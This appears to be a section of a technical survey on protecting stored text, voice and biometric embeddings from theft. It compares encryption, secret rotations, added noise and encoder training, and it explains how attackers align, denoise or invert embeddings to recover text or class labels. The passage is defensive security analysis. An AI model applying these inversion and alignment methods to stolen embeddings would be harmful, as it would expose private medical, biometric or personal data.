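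AES encryption works for deleted records because nobody needs to search them. A database has to decrypt live vectors before it can measure the distances between them. Encryption therefore protects the vectors on a stolen disk or backup if the key is stored elsewhere, but it doesn't protect them from an intruder in the running system.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the result. If the owner encrypts both the stored vectors and the queries, a thief who copies the store learns none of its geometry. Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, considers this too computationally demanding for searching a million documents. A version that needs less computation encrypts only the query and the similarity scores, which protects the person searching but leaves the stored vectors readable to a thief.

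Kurilenko tested the version that needs less computation, using CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic. The largest error in a similarity score was about 0.000002 and the top result never changed, so accuracy is not an obstacle. Packing the query more tightly cut the data the user had to upload by 74% to 87%, but raised the median search time by 14% to 26%. A buyer of "encrypted search" should ask which side of the comparison the product encrypts.

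### Secret rotations and scaling

Some products encrypt vectors in a way that roughly preserves the distances between them, so an ordinary database can search the encrypted vectors directly. IBM describes one such family, distance-comparison-preserving encryption, which keeps close vectors close but loses a little accuracy. CloakPipe, a software library, multiplies every vector by a secret orthogonal matrix, which rotates the vectors and may also reflect them. According to its documentation, nobody can recover the original embeddings from the results.

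A secret rotation does nothing to stop unpaired alignment. If Q is the secret matrix, then for any two stolen vectors

‖uᵢQ − uⱼQ‖ = ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

K-means therefore finds the same clusters as before, with the same distances between their centres, so an attacker who matches classes by distance faces the same problem.

An attacker who looks for a rotation is no worse off either. Suppose W maps the original victim vectors into the attacker's space. Then QᵀW maps the protected ones, because

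(uQ)(QᵀW) = uW

Multiplying the embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix Q does not prevent the attack. Training had already left the victim's space in an unknown orientation, so the attacker always had to search for the matrix W that aligns it with the reference set. Searching for QᵀW instead is the same problem. Shuffling the coordinates is a special case of this defence and fails for the same reason.

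A secret rotation forces thieves to align the embeddings when they could otherwise have skipped that step, for example because they had identified the victim's encoder and downloaded a copy. But a thief with a copy can build the reference set with the same encoder, so the two spaces differ by exactly a rotation. If the two sets have similar contents, alignment should be easier than in most of the experiments with separately trained encoders.

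Secret scaling, in which the owner multiplies every vector by the same hidden number, is weaker still. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that an attacker can undo it by dividing each vector by its own length, and they do not count it as a defence.

The key is another weak point, because the system needs it to process every new query. Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated 500 embeddings, tried to rebuild the text, and scored the results with Rouge-L on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.207 without the rotation and 0.073 with it, which is what vectors of almost pure noise give. The score was 0.215 after they reversed the rotation with the key, as an intruder could do after finding it in the server's configuration files. An attacker with known pairs doesn't need the key. Kurilenko recovered a secret rotation from about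 half as many pairs as the vectors had dimensions, and then identified 99.8% of the stored paragraphs by looking them up in a reference collection that contained them.

IronCore Labs sells a product that encrypts embeddings and slightly changes the distances between them, up to a limit the customer sets. The company reports that this severely degrades a text reconstruction attack, but the attacker in its test had trained on unencrypted vectors and not adapted to the encryption. Protection against label recovery depends on how large the changes are compared with the gaps between classes, as it does with noise.

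### Reversing the transformation without pairs

Long before modern embeddings, researchers knew that secret rotations were a weak defence. In *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006) attacked rotated census records with three columns (age, education and weekly working hours). Their attacker had no matched pairs of original and rotated records, only a separate sample from the same population, about 5% of the data. The attack finds the directions in which each set varies most and matches them in order. It tries every combination of signs to find which directions are reversed, much as Sun and colleagues later did for mirrored maps. The recovered records were very close to the originals.

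The number of sign combinations doubles with every added dimension, so this attack can't handle vectors of several hundred numbers, although later methods such as GeoWarP can. The attack also fails if the data vary about equally in every direction. A defender could arrange that by whitening the embeddings (rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction) before rotating them. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves that the means and covariances of whitened embeddings can't reveal the rotation between two sets. Finer structure, such as clusters, can still reveal it. Unlike rotation, whitening also changes the distances that the search relies on, so it can alter the results.

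The same approach partly works against a transformation that isn't a rotation. In *On the Invertibility of a Voice Privacy System Using Embedding Alignment*, Champion, Thebaud and colleagues (2021) attacked a system that disguises voices. For each speaker, the system finds the 200 least similar voices in an outside collection, averages a random 100 of them, and resynthesises the speech in the averaged voice. They treated the whole process as one rotation of the voice embeddings and estimated it with Wasserstein Procrustes.

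The attacker had recordings of 29 of the 40 speakers and disguised versions of them, but didn't know which belonged together. The researchers applied the reversed rotation to other disguised recordings and matched each result to the closest original voice. The match was correct for 57.4% of the women's recordings and 61.4% of the men's, compared with about 5% for guessing among 20 speakers. When the attacker knew the pairs, the figures were 59.8% and 60.0%, so hiding the pairs barely helped the defender.

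These figures depend on being able to run the disguising system, which a thief may be unable to do. The attacker used the system to retrain the network that computes the embeddings. With the original network, the figures fell to 24.1% and 39.4%. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on disguising voices, reports that researchers later tested whether attackers could also reverse disguises that use signal processing.

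### Separate keys and biometric templates

A single rotation fails because it turns every vector in the store the same way. Kurilenko's SHARD uses many rotations. It leaves a short part of each vector unprotected, containing the directions in which the data vary most, and uses this part to sort the vectors into cells. It then rotates the rest of each vector with a different secret key for each cell. In Kurilenko's tests, scoring with the full vectors ranked documents as well as the unprotected system did.

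The keys force an attacker with leaked pairs to collect pairs for every cell. They may give much less protection against an attacker who names clusters, because the unprotected part shows the coarse layout of the store, which may be all the attacker needs. Kurilenko did not test this. The unprotected part also makes replacing the keys after a theft less effective. When Kurilenko changed the keys and carried over between 25% and 90% of the records, the unprotected part and the length of the rest were enough to link at least 99.96% of those records to their old versions.

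ISO/IEC 24745 is a standard for protecting biometric data. Champion and colleagues summarise two of its requirements: an attacker must not be able to link protected data to other data sets, and recovering the original data must be computationally infeasible. Read strictly, the first requirement would also forbid matching stolen clusters to a reference set. But Champion and colleagues tested it by checking whether an attacker could tell that two recordings came from the same person. A system could pass that test and still reveal which digit someone drew.

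Otroshi Shahreza (2024), in *On the Information in Deep Biometric Templates*, presents MLP-Hash, which passes each biometric embedding through a neural network with random weights. The owner can cancel a stolen template and issue another by changing the weights. Otroshi Shahreza also combines such schemes with homomorphic encryption. The combination takes less computation than homomorphic encryption alone.

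Whether a scheme of this type hides the class depends on how many users share a key. If all users have the same key, two drawings of a 7 must still produce similar templates for recognition to work, so the ten digits probably still form ten clusters. If each user has a separate key, the thief can't pool different users' templates. A login system can use separate keys because it compares a new sample with one person's records, whereas a search engine has to compare each query with everyone's.

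Giving each user a separate key may still not protect handwritten digits. If one user's ten registered digits share a key and the scheme preserves distances, the thief can match the 45 distances between them against the reference set. These distances are less reliable because they come from single drawings instead of class averages, but the thief can try every user. A separate key for every stored vector would remove these distances too, provided the thief doesn't get the keys.

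### Why noise hides the text before the class

Noise changes the distances, which a rotation can't do. The owner adds a random number to every coordinate before storing a vector. This makes it harder to identify a single item, but the errors largely cancel out over a whole class. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the centre of n vectors is off by only

σ/√n

per coordinate, or about 0.03σ for n = 1,000. In 768 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.01 moves a single vector by about 0.28, but the centre of 1,000 vectors by about 0.009. An attacker who compares the distances between class centres sees practically the original ones.

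The class of a single vector is also harder to hide than that displacement suggests. Most of the noise points in directions that don't distinguish the two classes in question. To carry a vector from one class past the midpoint to another whose centre is at distance D, the noise must exceed D/2 along the one line that joins the centres. Its standard deviation along that line is σ, however many dimensions there are, so the probability is

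Φ(−D/2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The table applies this to a noise test by Chakraborttii and colleagues on 500 Wikipedia embeddings. They set the noise level with ε, the differential privacy parameter. The third column is the Rouge-L score of the rebuilt text, and the fourth is the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a search still finds. The last column is calculated for two tight classes whose centres are 0.4 apart, assuming the attacker knows both centres.

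| ε | σ | Text reconstruction | Neighbours found | Vectors pushed past the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.207 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 55.8% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.097 | 0.076 | 26.6% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.242 | 0.075 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.076 | 0.4% | 34% |
| 1 | 4.839 | 0.075 | 0.0% | 48% |

At ε = 50, the rebuilt text is hardly better than text generated from pure noise, and the search has lost almost three quarters of its neighbours, yet 98% of the vectors are still on the right side of the class boundary. Enough noise to hide the class would also stop the search from working. A real thief would do worse than the last column shows, because they must first find the clusters, and real classes are not tight. The reconstruction score stays around 0.073 however much noise is added, but text generated from noise gets the same score, so the reconstruction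 has failed by that point. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead take the steady score as evidence that noise never fully prevents reconstruction.

The formal guarantee leads to a similar conclusion. Under the strictest form of differential privacy, replacing one input with another changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For two equally common classes, a thief can then name the class of a single vector correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% at ε = 1, which meaningfully restricts the thief, but more than 99.99% at ε = 12. Kurilenko found that search was useless at ε = 1, scoring at most 0.011 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1. The only settings that matched SHARD's search quality had ε = 32,768.

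Many defences for text use a weaker version called metric differential privacy, in which the limit depends on how far apart the inputs are:

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) P(M(x′) = y)

Here M adds the noise, y is the stored result, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. The noise makes similar texts hard to tell apart, but very different ones may stay distinct. For example, two notes about diabetes can become interchangeable without either being mistaken for a note about a fracture. This keeps the search useful but also leaves the class visible to anyone who steals the embeddings.

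*Zero2Text* (2026) tests this version against an attack that rebuilds text by repeatedly querying the victim's encoder. On medical abstracts, the attack's Rouge-L score (out of 100) was 25.6 without a defence and 9.7 on random vectors. The strongest noise lowered the score to about 13.5, removing most of the attack's advantage over random vectors. Milder noise, with four times the privacy budget (ε), left it at about 23. The paper's emphasis on the attack's robustness is therefore fair for the milder settings. Because the paper sets ε per dimension, even the strongest noise gives a vector of 1,536 numbers a total ε of 384, which provides no guarantee that the class stays hidden.

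Noise light enough for a good search offers less protection than it first appears to. Feng and colleagues found that σ = 0.01 changed nDCG by at most 0.013 on ten document collections. On one of them, it cut the attack's score for recovered words from 0.97 to 0.44. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, then showed that an attacker can remove part of this noise without ever seeing a clean embedding. They train a network h to minimise

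‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where y is a noisy vector with d coordinates. The first term keeps the output close to y. The divergence, div h(y), measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in y, so the second term discourages the network from copying the noise. On average, the whole expression equals the squared error against the clean embedding, which the attacker can't measure directly.

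The network removed 29% of the squared error from GTR embeddings and 24% from GTE embeddings. With further training, the complete attack on GTR raised the BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, from 0.19 to 0.49, compared with 0.63 for clean embeddings. Rebuilding the text required queries to the encoder, but the denoising step needs only noisy vectors and the value of σ, so a thief could also use it before clustering. The thief might estimate σ from the directions in which the stolen vectors vary least, since the noise adds σ² to the variance in every direction.

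Adding noise while training the encoder doesn't help. *DP-Forward* (2023) explains that this usual method of private training protects the training data but not the embeddings that the finished encoder computes for new inputs.

Storing an embedding's numbers less precisely works like adding mild noise. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that with one byte per number, the Rouge-L score of the rebuilt text fell only from 0.207 to 0.193. With one bit per number, the score was 0.123, so the attack kept more than a third of its advantage over pure noise.

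### Training the encoder to hide the class

An owner who controls the encoder can train it to leave out a sensitive attribute. Adversarial training does this by training a second network to predict the attribute from the embedding and penalising the encoder when the prediction is correct. This is reasonable for an attribute the system doesn't need, such as which hand a person wrote with. Many owners of text embeddings can't do this because they use someone else's encoder, and Chen, Xu and Bjerva call the method ineffective for text encoders that are available only as a black box.

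Training an encoder to make classes overlap can't work as a defence when the label is what the system must recognise. A bank's program that checks a handwritten PIN has to tell a 7 from a 1. If training made the digits overlap until the best possible classifier was right 60% of the time, neither a thief nor the bank could do better than 60%. The bank has an advantage over the thief because it knows how its own encoder arranges the digits, but successful alignment removes that advantage.

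*Eguard* (2024) has a similar limit. It trains an extra network to remove information about the wording from text embeddings while keeping them useful for other tasks, and reports protecting over 95% of the words from reconstruction. But if an owner can still sort the protected embeddings by topic, they still contain information about the topic.

Feng and colleagues' own defence replaces each document's embedding with the embeddings of ten questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and the database stores their embeddings in random order. An attacker who inverts one of these embeddings gets a question instead of the document. The database has to hold ten times as many vectors, and the change in nDCG across the ten collections ranged from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.038. But the questions are still about the document's subject, and their embeddings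 had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.83 with the document's, depending on the collection. A question about insulin doses would probably fall in the diabetes cluster, so this defence may hide the wording of a medical note without hiding the diagnosis.

A more promising option is to train the encoder towards full neural collapse, which keeps the classes apart but makes them interchangeable. The owner's classifier would work just as well, because the owner has the label for each cluster. This suits a system that only has to recognise a fixed set of classes, but not a search engine, where asthma has to be closer to bronchitis than to a fracture. The defence would fail if the attacker knew one label per class, or if the classes had very different frequencies. None of the studies discussed here tests it as a defence.

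### Which attackers the defences have faced

Only two of these defences seem to have been tested against an attacker who aligns the data without paired examples, and neither test measured how well the attacker could recover class labels from stolen embeddings.

| Defence | Test without pairs | Tests with more access |
|---|---|---|
| Secret rotation | Recovery of census values (Liu, Giannella and Kargupta) | Text reconstruction with the key (Chakraborttii and colleagues); paragraph lookup with known pairs (Kurilenko) |
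| Voice disguise | Recovery of the speaker (Champion and colleagues) | The same, with known pairs |
| A key per cell | None | Alignment with known pairs; text reconstruction (Kurilenko) |
| Noise | None | Text reconstruction (Wang and colleagues; *Zero2Text*) |
| Removing the wording | None | Text reconstruction (*Eguard*) |
| Replacing documents with questions | None | Text reconstruction (Feng and colleagues) |

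*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work that used Laplace noise, a common alternative to Gaussian noise, to defend against attribute inference. Attribute inference is closer to label recovery than reconstructing text from embeddings is.

How well a defence prevents text reconstruction doesn't show how well it prevents label recovery. The reconstruction attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues surveyed use encoder access or leaked pairs, so a defence that fails against them might still stop a thief who has neither. For example, it might add enough noise that an unpaired method, such as the vec2vec translator of Jha and colleagues, fails to train. Rebuilding a text is also harder than identifying its class, so a defence that reduces every reconstruction to nonsense can still leave the labels recoverable.
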